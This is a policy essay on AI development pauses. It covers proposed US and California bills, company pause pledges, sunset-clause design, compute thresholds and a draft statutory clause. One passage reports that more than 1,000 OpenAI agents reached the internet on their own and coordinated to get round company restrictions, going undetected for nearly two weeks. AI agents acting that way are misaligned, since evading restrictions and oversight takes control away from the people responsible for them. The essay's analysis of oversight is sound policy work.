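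In December 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, a bill that would limit the pace of AI development from 1 April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the largest developers could use only a set share of their computation for frontier research and development. They would also have to wait for a period after last changing a model before using it to automate that research. The limits would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it partly because it would allow time to arrange a more durable slowdown. They think a stricter arrangement should follow a temporary limit, whereas Sanders's pause on advanced AI would give way to licensed development.

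### What the companies promised

Companies have also promised pauses. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes three such promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without better safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause scaling, delay releases or do both if its models outpaced its safety measures.

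Each promised pause would end when the company decided that its safeguards were adequate. The company would also decide whether the pause needed to begin, and it could rewrite the promise at any time. OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

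Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Seven months later, Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a way to make the companies keep their promises. They quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise without mentioning that the company had since changed it.

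The revisions support both the sponsors' view that voluntary promises are weak and the companies' complaint that a pause by one developer is hard to sustain. A law would remove that difficulty among American companies, but not between them and foreign ones.

### The case for leaving out a date

| Proposal | Date | Ending condition | Who decides | Who could prolong it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
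| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | Confidence that risks are manageable | Nobody named | Laboratories or governments | Unclear after six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Governments | Prohibition continues |
| Data centre bill, S. 4214 | None | Laws meeting the listed aims, with an express termination | Congress | Congress, by not legislating | Construction stays halted |
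| Sanders and Casar's pause | None | A working department with rules | In practice, the executive branch | The president, Senate or department, by delay | Pause continues |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | None | None | Congress, by repeal | No extension needed | Ban continues |
| MIRI's draft agreement | None | Development without the named risks | Member governments | Member governments | Halt continues |
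| Company promises | None | Adequate safeguards | The company | The company | Company stays paused, unless it changes its policy |

None of these bills has become law, and the federal ones will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Cappelletti thought the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January, as Hashim and colleagues note, but a bill that Trump opposed would still face his veto.

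In their announcements, Sanders and his co-sponsors argue that certain protections have to exist before development continues, though they do not argue directly against an end date. In March Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, said the data centre moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". In September Sanders and Casar pointed to an incident in July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got on to the internet on their own and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. If companies cannot control their systems, waiting six months does not by itself make it safe to continue.

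Leaving out the date also changes who has to act. A company that disliked regulation could wait out a six-month pause and then resume training. Under either of Sanders's bills, it would need Congress to legislate or the new department to open, so it would have a reason to press for those steps. But ordinary political deadlock could prolong the pause even if the danger had passed, or had never been as great as the sponsors thought. Axios reports that some critics of Sanders's position think warnings of catastrophe are partly hype for the AI industry, and that politicians should concentrate on the technology's present effects. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* correctly described the data centre moratorium as one of "unspecified length".

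Even some people who worry about superintelligence have withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it does not address the possibility that developers in China would continue while American ones waited. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence and to use export controls, but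 the pause would end when a federal department was ready, even if no other country had agreed to stop.

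## How far does an AI pause resemble the suspension of Home Rule?

The resemblance depends on which part of AI policy is compared to Home Rule. It could be the training of more capable models, which a pause would suspend with the expectation that training could resume later. It could also be AI regulation, a reform that governments have put off because something else seemed more urgent. The two comparisons lead to different warnings, and a supporter and an opponent of a pause could each find one that suits their position.

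Nobody appears to have made either comparison in print. Writers on AI pauses usually look to treaties instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for enforcing a worldwide pause, draws on nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons control, financial regulation and emergency mobilisation. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites nuclear arms control, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris climate agreement. These are better guides than the Suspensory Act to checking what a rival country is doing, but they are less help with a domestic law that postpones something and then has to end.

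### Two ways of matching the cases

| In 1914 | If training stands for Home Rule | If regulation stands for Home Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalists, who had to wait | Developers | Supporters of regulation |
| Unionists, who objected | People who think development is unsafe | Companies that object to the rules |
| The war | A period when nobody can control the risks | Competition with China |
| The Amending Bill | Safety rules still to be written | Changes to make the rules workable |
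| Westminster rule, which continued | Use of existing models | Training without the new rules |
| Warning | The pause may overrun and end in something else | The rules may never apply |

If training stands for Home Rule, developers are in Redmond's position. They accept a delay in return for a promise that they can resume training later, and somebody is supposed to write safety rules during the delay. The Irish record suggests that the delay may run far past its original end date, and that the rules may never be written if extending the delay is easier than agreeing on them. A pause based on a promise of unspecified safety rules would have the same weakness as the promised Amending Bill, which Connell, in the magazine History Ireland, describes as "left undefined".

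An AI pause only loosely resembles the suspension of Home Rule, because it would take away a freedom companies already have, whereas Home Rule had not yet taken effect. Companies would probably press harder to end a pause than Redmond could to end the suspension, and they would not depend on voters' patience as his party did.

If AI regulation is the equivalent of Home Rule, its supporters are the ones waiting, while companies carry on as Westminster did. The European and Colorado postponements fit this pattern, and so, up to a point, does a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Redmond had an Act on the statute book, whereas the clause's backers offered no federal law in return, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since complained. The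 commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The Irish case can be read as a warning against postponing a reform. Smith (2014), in *The Liberals and Ireland 1912–16*, thinks the suspension was even more disastrous than the government's rebuff to Redmond over an Irish brigade or its decision to bring Carson into office, because the Nationalists had won Home Rule by constitutional means. A supporter of an AI pause could reasonably cite this history to argue that safeguards should start at once. An opponent could cite the eleven extensions to argue that a one-year pause might last six years.

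Delaying AI regulation is closer in legal form to the suspension of Home Rule, because the law exists, its start is postponed and existing arrangements continue. A pause on training is the more useful comparison for working out how a pause would end, since it also comes with a promise that something may begin later. But several differences limit how useful the Irish case is for that purpose.

### Enforcing a halt

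Ministers could suspend Home Rule simply by not starting it. They needed no inspectors, and nobody could have run an Irish government in secret. Enforcement would have become a problem only when the suspension ended and Ulster refused to obey a Dublin parliament. In an AI pause, enforcement would be a problem from the first day, because companies would have to stop profitable work that outsiders cannot easily see.

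The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already order such a halt with very little preparation. The simplest version in the group's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, and auditors with the access of a senior employee would check that they did. Companies could still stockpile training data and make existing models cheaper to run.

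An exemption for safety research would be harder to police, because much of that research also makes models more capable. The group would require companies to publish nearly everything they do with computing power reserved for safety, so a company that used it to improve its products would be sharing the results with its competitors.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace set by law. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. His company would lose business in a pause, so his view that one is undesirable deserves somewhat less weight. The AI Futures Project's proposal is a fairly direct reply to his claim that a pause is infeasible, at least for a pause within one country.

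A larger difficulty is that an AI pause might depend on other countries. The Suspensory Act needed no foreign government's co-operation, although the timing of the peace treaties affected when it would end. An American pause would cover most of the relevant hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But the AI Futures Project estimates that China is only four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A pause as long as the Irish suspension would last about six times that long.

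Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they would catch up more slowly if those stopped improving. Gan builds this into a model of an agreement between two countries, in which the weaker one starts six months behind but needs twelve months to overtake a rival that has stopped. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the weaker country needs less time if it starts cheating later. It would need 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two.

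In the same example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only until month 18.9, after which catching up would take less than 6.9 months. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the two governments would have no reason to begin it if monitoring cost twice as much.

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not evidence for them. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If the winner were instead the first country to build AI better than top human experts, the leader in this example would still win after restarting. Gan is right more generally that a country has less time to respond to cheating as chips accumulate. The Irish suspension became harder to end as it went on, but not harder to enforce.

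Governments could reduce the problem by preparing. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international co-ordination. The institute recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The AI Futures Project warns that without such work, countries that wanted to stop quickly might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

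An AI pause has the advantage that researchers could keep studying the models they already had, whereas the suspension of 1914 forbade any steps towards a Dublin parliament. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that such study would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

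### How fast the technology moves

Irish opinion moved away from the Home Rule Act while its text stayed the same, but a parliament in Dublin was still recognisably what the Act had provided for. The technology that an AI pause restrains would not stay recognisable. More efficient training methods gradually weaken a compute threshold, so how long the threshold remains effective depends heavily on how fast those methods improve.

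The most common estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that figure, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives it more exactly as 2.83, or a halving every eight months. Both take it from the same 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

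Other methods give less consistent results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computation and found that their scores on its capability scale rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year. The economist David Roodman gives a much higher figure in *The plunging price of thought* (2026), finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. But he measures the cost of using models, while a compute threshold applies to training them.

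Hardware is also growing quickly. Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. His colleague Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Most of this growth comes from buying more chips. The computation that a dollar buys grows only about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

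The computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster still, about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if this continued until 2030, the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much computation as today's. Individual companies may struggle to add chips that fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a rough guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to planning and construction time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. It adds that training runs might still grow fivefold a year, since a company can devote more of its existing chips to one run.

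### A threshold after 75 months

Suppose that a law forbids training runs above 10^25 operations and that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Home Rule stayed suspended for about 75 months, or 6.25 years. Over that time the requirement would fall by a factor of 3^6.25, or about 960. A model that took just over 10^25 operations at the start would take about 10^22 at the end, so an unchanged threshold would no longer cover it.

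Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second need about twelve days to carry out 10^25 operations. After 75 months, ten of the same chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. An inspector can find ten thousand chips in a data centre fairly easily, but ten would be harder to find because they would fit in an office.

The result depends heavily on the rate. The table shows how many chips the same twelve-day job needs at both ends of the published range, at the usual estimate of three, and at a lower rate that a pause might produce.

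| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips after 12 months | Chips after 75 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6,700 | 790 |
| 2 times | 5,000 | 130 |
| 3 times | 3,300 | 10 |
| 6 times | 1,700 | Fewer than one |

Better hardware would let more developers afford a training run, but it would not change the number of operations, so it would not affect whether the run crossed the threshold. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation each year, the two trends together would make the model about 5,000 times cheaper to train by the end.

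A pause might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many efficiency gains come from using more computation, and that the growth of training runs may explain more of the measured progress than the passage of time. If so, a law that stopped runs from growing would also hold back much of the improvement in efficiency.

Some efficiency gains might also be of little use to a developer staying well below the threshold. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives the invented example of a technique that improves efficiency fourfold in a run of 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times in one of 10^20. An estimate that assumes a steady threefold fall could therefore understate how much computation a developer would need after 75 months. Davidson doubts that the effect matters much over the few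 months between a company's measurements, but a pause could last for years.

The opposite could also happen, because developers who could not train larger models would have a strong incentive to get more from smaller ones, and no current proposal except MIRI's draft treaty would clearly forbid that research. The threefold rate is therefore a fair starting assumption for a short pause but doubtful for one of six years. Even at half that rate, a 75-month pause would leave the threshold about thirteen times too high to catch the original capability.

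Ministers could renew the suspension of Home Rule unchanged and it still worked. If officials renewed an AI pause with the same numerical limit, however, it would gradually stop restraining the development it was meant to restrain.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Some critics of a pause worry about an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that developers could exploit all at once when the restriction ended. The central question, set out in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, is whether capabilities would then grow at their old rate or catch up to where they would have been without the pause. The delay would last if they grew at the old rate, but a complete catch-up would replace years of gradual change with a sudden jump, giving regulators and the public less time to react.

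The AI Futures Project supports slowing AI but warns that chips kept idle under an international agreement could produce "a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". A takeoff is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The project has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which neither side could expect to keep its chips if the deal collapsed. The problem is smaller for a short pause in one country, because unused chips would have less time to build up.

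*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much catching up to expect. It models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts in almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is allowed to train with it.

If developers stop for the first twelve months, they resume with four times their earlier computing power. They then need about eleven months for work that would have taken eighteen. They finish at about month 23 by Gan's formula, so a one-year pause delays completion by roughly five months. On these assumptions, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because progress is faster after the pause but does not make up all the lost time.

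Whether the faster progress is dangerous depends on what causes the danger. Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which grows with time, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. In Gan's calculation, an early one-year pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because developers would spend less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance of catastrophe. But the calculation assumes that the speed of an advance doesn't affect its risk. People who worry about an overhang think rapid advances are more dangerous, and if they are right, the benefit could disappear.

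Gan's model also leaves out much of the case for expecting a lasting slowdown. It assumes that developers could use all their new chips as soon as the pause ends, despite having had no practice with larger runs. It also assumes that the supply of chips would grow as fast during a pause as it would without one, although companies might order fewer if they could not use them for training. Finally, it omits the efficiency gains that, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, developers find only by working at larger scales.

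Stopping research into efficiency as well would not necessarily remove the overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that, if very capable AI is close, halting that work can make the eventual takeoff faster. Money and hardware would keep accumulating, so developers could run more AI researchers at once when the takeoff began. That result also depends on the assumptions chosen, and nobody has paused frontier training for long enough to test either view. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* still lists the danger from stockpiled computing power as an open question.

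How quickly chips accumulate during a pause would depend on what the pause covers. Sanders's data centre bill would slow the accumulation of American chips, whereas his pause on frontier AI would let it continue. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for a short halt, companies would use their chips to serve customers, and the revenue would pay for more chips.

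## How should the end of an AI pause be written into law?

An AI pause would become harder to manage over time, because training methods would improve and unused chips would pile up. Its drafters would therefore need to decide at the start how it would end. They have four main options: a fixed sunset, a renewable term, an ending condition with no date, or a condition with a long-stop date. A renewable term has an end date, like a fixed sunset, but the law gives someone a quicker way to change that date than passing a new Act.

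| Form | Example | If nobody acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sunset | US ban on some assault weapons, 1994 | The measure ends | It ends while the danger remains |
| Renewable term | British powers over terrorism suspects, 2011 | The measure ends | Renewal becomes a habit |
| Condition, no date | Sanders and Casar's pause | The measure continues | Nobody ever declares the condition met |
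| Condition with long-stop date | European Commission's 2025 proposal on high-risk AI | The measure ends on the last date | The date arrives with the work unfinished |

The legal scholar Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default. A temporary law lapses unless legislators extend it, and a permanent one stays in force unless they repeal it. The default matters a great deal because passing a law usually takes more effort than blocking one. Elbridge Gerry made a similar argument when the first US Congress was deciding whether a law on import duties should expire. He said that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. Similarly, supporters of an AI pause with no end date would need to control only the presidency or one house to keep it, while opponents of a pause with an end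 date would need the same control to stop an extension.

Some conditions are easier to verify than others. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) sorts them by legal certainty. A formal condition depends on something in an official record, such as the passing of another Act. A semi-formal condition depends on information a public authority publishes, such as an unemployment figure. A non-formal condition depends on a private source, such as a market price, or on information the public cannot see. Gangur's extreme example is a law that lapses when it "is no longer in the public interest", with nobody named to decide when that is.

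By this standard, the data centre bill, S. 4214, has a formal condition, because Congress would have to pass a law expressly ending the moratorium. The condition of "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement on superintelligence is non-formal. A condition that a department be "fully staffed" falls between the two, and is closer to formal if someone has to announce that it has been met.

### Do temporary laws end?

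The best-studied temporary laws are those against terrorism, and legislators have usually renewed them. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites an international study by John Finn, which concluded that such laws very rarely expire. Congress set sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, its main response to the attacks of September 2001, to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed the Act several times after very little evaluation. *Do sunset clauses work?* (Blackbourn, 2016) found that sunset clauses had rarely ended anti-terrorism measures in Britain or Australia either. *Snoozing Democracy* (Kouroutakis and Ranchordas) calls them "democracy's snooze button" because legislators use them to put off decisions about extraordinary powers.

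By contrast, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws in the study had expired. Such laws had become more common, rising from about 3% of new laws in the first Israeli parliament to 15% in the nineteenth.

Both findings can be right, because anti-terrorism laws are unusual. A legislator who lets one lapse risks being blamed for the next attack, and the people it restricts have little political influence. A legislator who let an AI pause lapse would also risk being blamed for a later disaster, but the pause would restrict some of the richest companies in the world, which have more influence.

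Even a security law can lapse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and Congress had kept it in force for nearly two decades. In April 2026, Republican rebels defeated extensions of five years and 18 months. The House then passed a 45-day extension by 261 votes to 111, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2026). In June, the House rejected a further three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*.

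The US surveillance law expired on 12 June amid distrust of the president's conduct of national security, according to *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (States Newsroom, 2026). *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the House deadlock to a separate dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies. Legislators could likewise use a vote on an AI pause as leverage in other disputes, and end the pause for reasons that have little to do with AI.

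### Are the reviews real?

Britain has a poor record of reviewing laws when they come up for renewal, though supporters of sunset clauses also expect them to prompt such reviews. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the control orders that Parliament had created for terrorism suspects in 2005, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018). In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to renew the powers that replaced control orders for another five years. One member said he had expected to hear how the powers had worked, but had not heard this. The full House then approved the renewal without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

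Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had stronger safeguards on paper. It was to expire after two years, and the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. If members voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them. Molloy and colleagues report that the debate on the first of these votes lasted about an hour and a half. The official equality watchdog complained that the government's regular reports gave minimal detail and did not cover the effect on human rights.

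Expert reviews may not help legislators much when a law is due to expire. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) expected that a forthcoming report by Australia's independent monitor of security laws would have little influence on whether Parliament renewed some questioning and detention powers. Kysar (2011), a law professor, doubts that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information.

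Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, makes the more serious charge that a sunset clause makes an excessive law easier to pass, because worried legislators expect to correct it later, which they then fail to do. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, mention critics who call the sunset a "spoonful of sugar" for bad legislation. An end date could similarly win votes for an AI pause from legislators who would reject it if they expected it to last six years.

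Sunsets also have defenders. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that the repeated renewals of Section 702 improved deliberation. Finn thinks sunsets should be judged by whether they bring the better information and deliberation they promise, not by how many laws expire. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises a study of American states which found that sunsets work best when legislators might let a law expire and must actively choose to keep it. Most of the critics' examples don't meet the first of these conditions, since few of the people involved thought the powers would lapse.

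### How long would renewals last?

A simple model shows how much the chance of renewal matters. Suppose that a pause runs for twelve months and that somebody can then renew it for six months at a time. Let p be the chance of each renewal, and assume that it stays the same and does not depend on earlier decisions. The chance of exactly n renewals followed by a refusal is p^n × (1 − p), and the average number of renewals is p/(1 − p). The average length of the pause in months is therefore:

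12 + 6p/(1 − p)

On average, the pause is renewed once and lasts 18 months at p = 0.5, and is renewed nine times and lasts 66 months at p = 0.9. The last column of the table shows the results if the law caps the pause at 36 months, which allows at most four renewals.

| Chance of each renewal (p) | Average length, no cap | Chance of reaching 36 months | Average length, 36-month cap |
|---|---|---|---|
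| 0.5 | 18 months | 6% | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 30 months | 32% | 24 months |
| 0.9 | 66 months | 66% | 31 months |
| 0.95 | 126 months | 81% | 33 months |

Small changes in p matter most when renewal is already likely. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 adds a year to the average pause, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds five years. Uncertainty about p also lengthens the expected pause. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the average is 42 months, but assuming the midpoint of 0.7 gives only 26 months.

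Ministers extended the suspension of Home Rule all eleven times it came up for renewal. If each renewal independently had a 90% chance of happening, eleven in a row would occur about 31% of the time, compared with about once in 2,000 if the chance were 50%.

p depends heavily on who renews the pause. A minister who supports a pause and can extend it by signing an order will nearly always do so. According to the legal blog I-CONnect, Antonios Kouroutakis, who has written a book on sunset clauses, treats renewal under such powers as formally distinct from a true sunset.

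Requiring a vote lowers p, but how much depends on the procedure. Under Britain's negative procedure, a minister's order takes effect unless one House objects, so legislators can renew a measure by ignoring it. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to approve, though a government with a secure majority will usually win. Canada's anti-terrorism law of 2001 required both Houses to approve an extension, and the powers lapsed in 2007 when a minority government lost the vote in the Commons.

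In the United States, an extension would normally need approval from the House, the Senate and the president. If each approved 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would approve 73% of the time. The average pause would then last 28 months instead of 66. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because one party may control all three and then lose one at the next election.

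Legislators are probably also more likely to approve shorter extensions. The House refused to renew Section 702 for five years or for 18 months but accepted 45 days. Halving the renewal period may therefore double the number of renewal votes without shortening the pause.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* identifies another influence on p. In its model, renewal depends on which permanent policy would apply once the temporary one expires, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. Legislators who fear unrestricted training will keep renewing an AI pause if that is what would follow it, but some of them will let the pause end if it would be replaced by a licensing system they can tolerate. The drafter therefore influences how long the pause lasts by choosing what follows it, even without changing the renewal procedure.

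### Should there be a date at all?

Opponents of any expiry date argue that companies would wait for it. Gersen explains that if a law will expire after three years, its opponents have little reason to spend money on repealing it in the second, because they can block its renewal more cheaply in the third. During a twelve-month pause, a developer could collect data, design its next model and lobby against an extension. It could then start the training run it had planned, and the pause would only have delayed the danger.

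But waiting out the pause is much less attractive to companies if they won't regain their old freedom when it ends. A company that expects licensing after the pause has a reason to help write workable rules. A deadline can also put pressure on officials. Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses*, compares a sunset clause to an alarm clock that gives an inactive authority an incentive to act.

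The danger might also outlast the term. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control more capable models, so any date is partly a guess. Legislators could extend a pause if the research is unfinished, but Section 702 shows that they might fail to extend a law even when many of them think it necessary.

A lapse in an AI pause would also be harder to repair than the lapse of Section 702, which did not force surveillance to stop at once. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the government would lose its authority once the surveillance court's existing approvals ran out. Michigan Public (2026) reported that companies that refused to co-operate in the meantime risked fines of $250,000 a day. Congress could restore the law later with limited harm. If an AI pause lapsed for three months, a developer could finish a large training run,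 and no later law could reliably recover every copy of the model. This is a good reason to reject a plain sunset that returns companies to unregulated training.

The first argument against leaving out an end date is that nothing would then force lawmakers to review the pause. The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in *Federalist 26* because it would make Congress reconsider the need for an army and vote on it in public. The authorisation for military force that Congress passed in 2001 against those responsible for the September 11 attacks had no expiry date, and presidents later relied on it to fight groups that had not existed when it passed. Lauenroth thinks an expiry date would almost certainly have produced a narrower law.

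Supporters of an undated pause can rightly answer that legislators are free to review it whenever they like, and that a compulsory debate may last only 32 minutes. But once a pause is in force, the people content with it can avoid a vote indefinitely. In a foreword to Molloy and colleagues' study, the constitutional scholar Lord Norton gives the example of Britain's Easter Act of 1928, which Parliament passed to fix the date of Easter but no minister has ever brought into force.

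An undated pause could also lose the consent of the people it restricts. Investors and employees can plan around a date, and they may accept a severe rule more readily if they know when it ends. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordas, 2015) suggests that some temporary uncertainty may be worth having if it keeps the law in step with society, but that uncertainty is easier to accept when it has a limit. Supporters of an undated pause may reply that people accept many permanent prohibitions, such as the ban on biological weapons, because they believe the danger is real. However, governments do not describe that ban as temporary. If they promise a pause and never end it, even its supporters may conclude that they were misled.

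A condition with a long-stop date seems the best of the four forms, provided the law sets a default safer than unregulated training for after that date. Without such a default the choice is much harder, because someone who thinks a single model could cause a catastrophe would have good reason to prefer no date at all.

### A sample clause

Molloy and colleagues advise drafters to state plainly what expires and when, who will review it, and by what procedure. They recommend naming a calendar date where possible. Canada's 2001 law instead set expiry for the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after the end of 2006, a date few people outside Parliament could have worked out. A clause for a pause on large training runs could read as follows.

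> (1) From 1 January 2028 until the pause ends, nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^25 operations. The pause ends on 31 December 2028 unless this section provides for another date. (2) A Commission of seven members, serving six-year terms, will supervise the pause. It may act while at least four members are in office. Nobody who has worked for or invested in a frontier AI developer in the previous two years may serve. (3) By 30 April 2028 the Commission must publish tests of whether developers can reliably detect and stop attempts by their most capable models to evade human control. Two teams independent of the developers must carry out the tests. If the Commission finds that developers have passed, the pause ends 60 days after it publishes that finding. (4) The legislature may extend the pause by up to six months at a time. Each House must hold a recorded vote on the extension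 alone, at least 30 days after the Commission reports on the pause. (5) The pause ends on 31 December 2030 at the latest. (6) By 30 September 2028 the government must introduce a bill to regulate training runs after the pause. If it does not, the Commission must publish a draft bill by 31 October, and each House must vote by 30 November on whether to consider it. (7) During the pause, developers may continue safety research on existing models. The Commission may write rules, train inspectors and examine plans for later training runs. (8) Every six months the Commission must review the limit in subsection (1). It may lower the limit, but not below 10^23 operations, to keep covering models as capable as those covered at the start. (9) After the pause, nobody may carry out a training run above the limit without a licence. The Commission must license a developer that admits inspectors and meets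 its published safety rules. It must decide within 90 days and give reasons, and the developer may appeal to a court. These rules apply until the legislature replaces them. (10) The end of the pause does not cancel penalties for earlier breaches.

The test in subsection (3) is the hardest part to write. The Commission has to publish it before anyone knows the results, so that neither side can easily change the standard afterwards. Publication also ties the condition to a definite moment, which Gangur's non-formal conditions lack. But passing the test would show only that developers can control the models they already have. The pause restrains the training of more capable models, so the Commission would still have to infer that the same safeguards would work on those.

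An independent body suits this job better than the department that enforces the pause. Molloy and colleagues observe that enforcement agencies have the best data but tend to report favourably on their own work. Somebody should check the Commission too. Manns (2025) proposes in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, compare the costs and benefits of major regulations with officials' original predictions. They could make the same comparison for a pause.

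Extension requires a separate vote to keep Congress from attaching it to spending laws that members cannot easily reject, as it repeatedly did with its moratorium on internet taxes. The 30-day rule is meant to give legislators information that British MPs often lacked, though they may not read it. In the United States, the president would also have to sign each extension. Without a special rule allowing the Senate to decide by a simple majority, 41 senators could normally end the pause by blocking a vote on extending it.

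The cap in subsection (5) allows four extensions, which reduces the average pause from 66 months to 31 at p = 0.9. A later legislature could still pass a new ban, but that would take a full Act, with the debate that an extension avoids.

The government has to introduce the successor bill three months before the first term ends. If no extension were allowed until it had done so, ministers who wanted the pause to end could end it by doing nothing. Subsection (6) lets the Commission supply a draft instead, so ministers gain nothing by delaying. The clause requires legislators only to vote on whether to consider the bill, since nobody can oblige them to agree on it.

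The preparatory work in subsection (7) resembles what the Welsh Church did while it waited for disestablishment. If the Commission has trained its inspectors and read the developers' plans, it can begin licensing on the first day. Officials who work closely with companies for two or three years may come to share their views, which is one reason to exclude people with recent ties to the industry.

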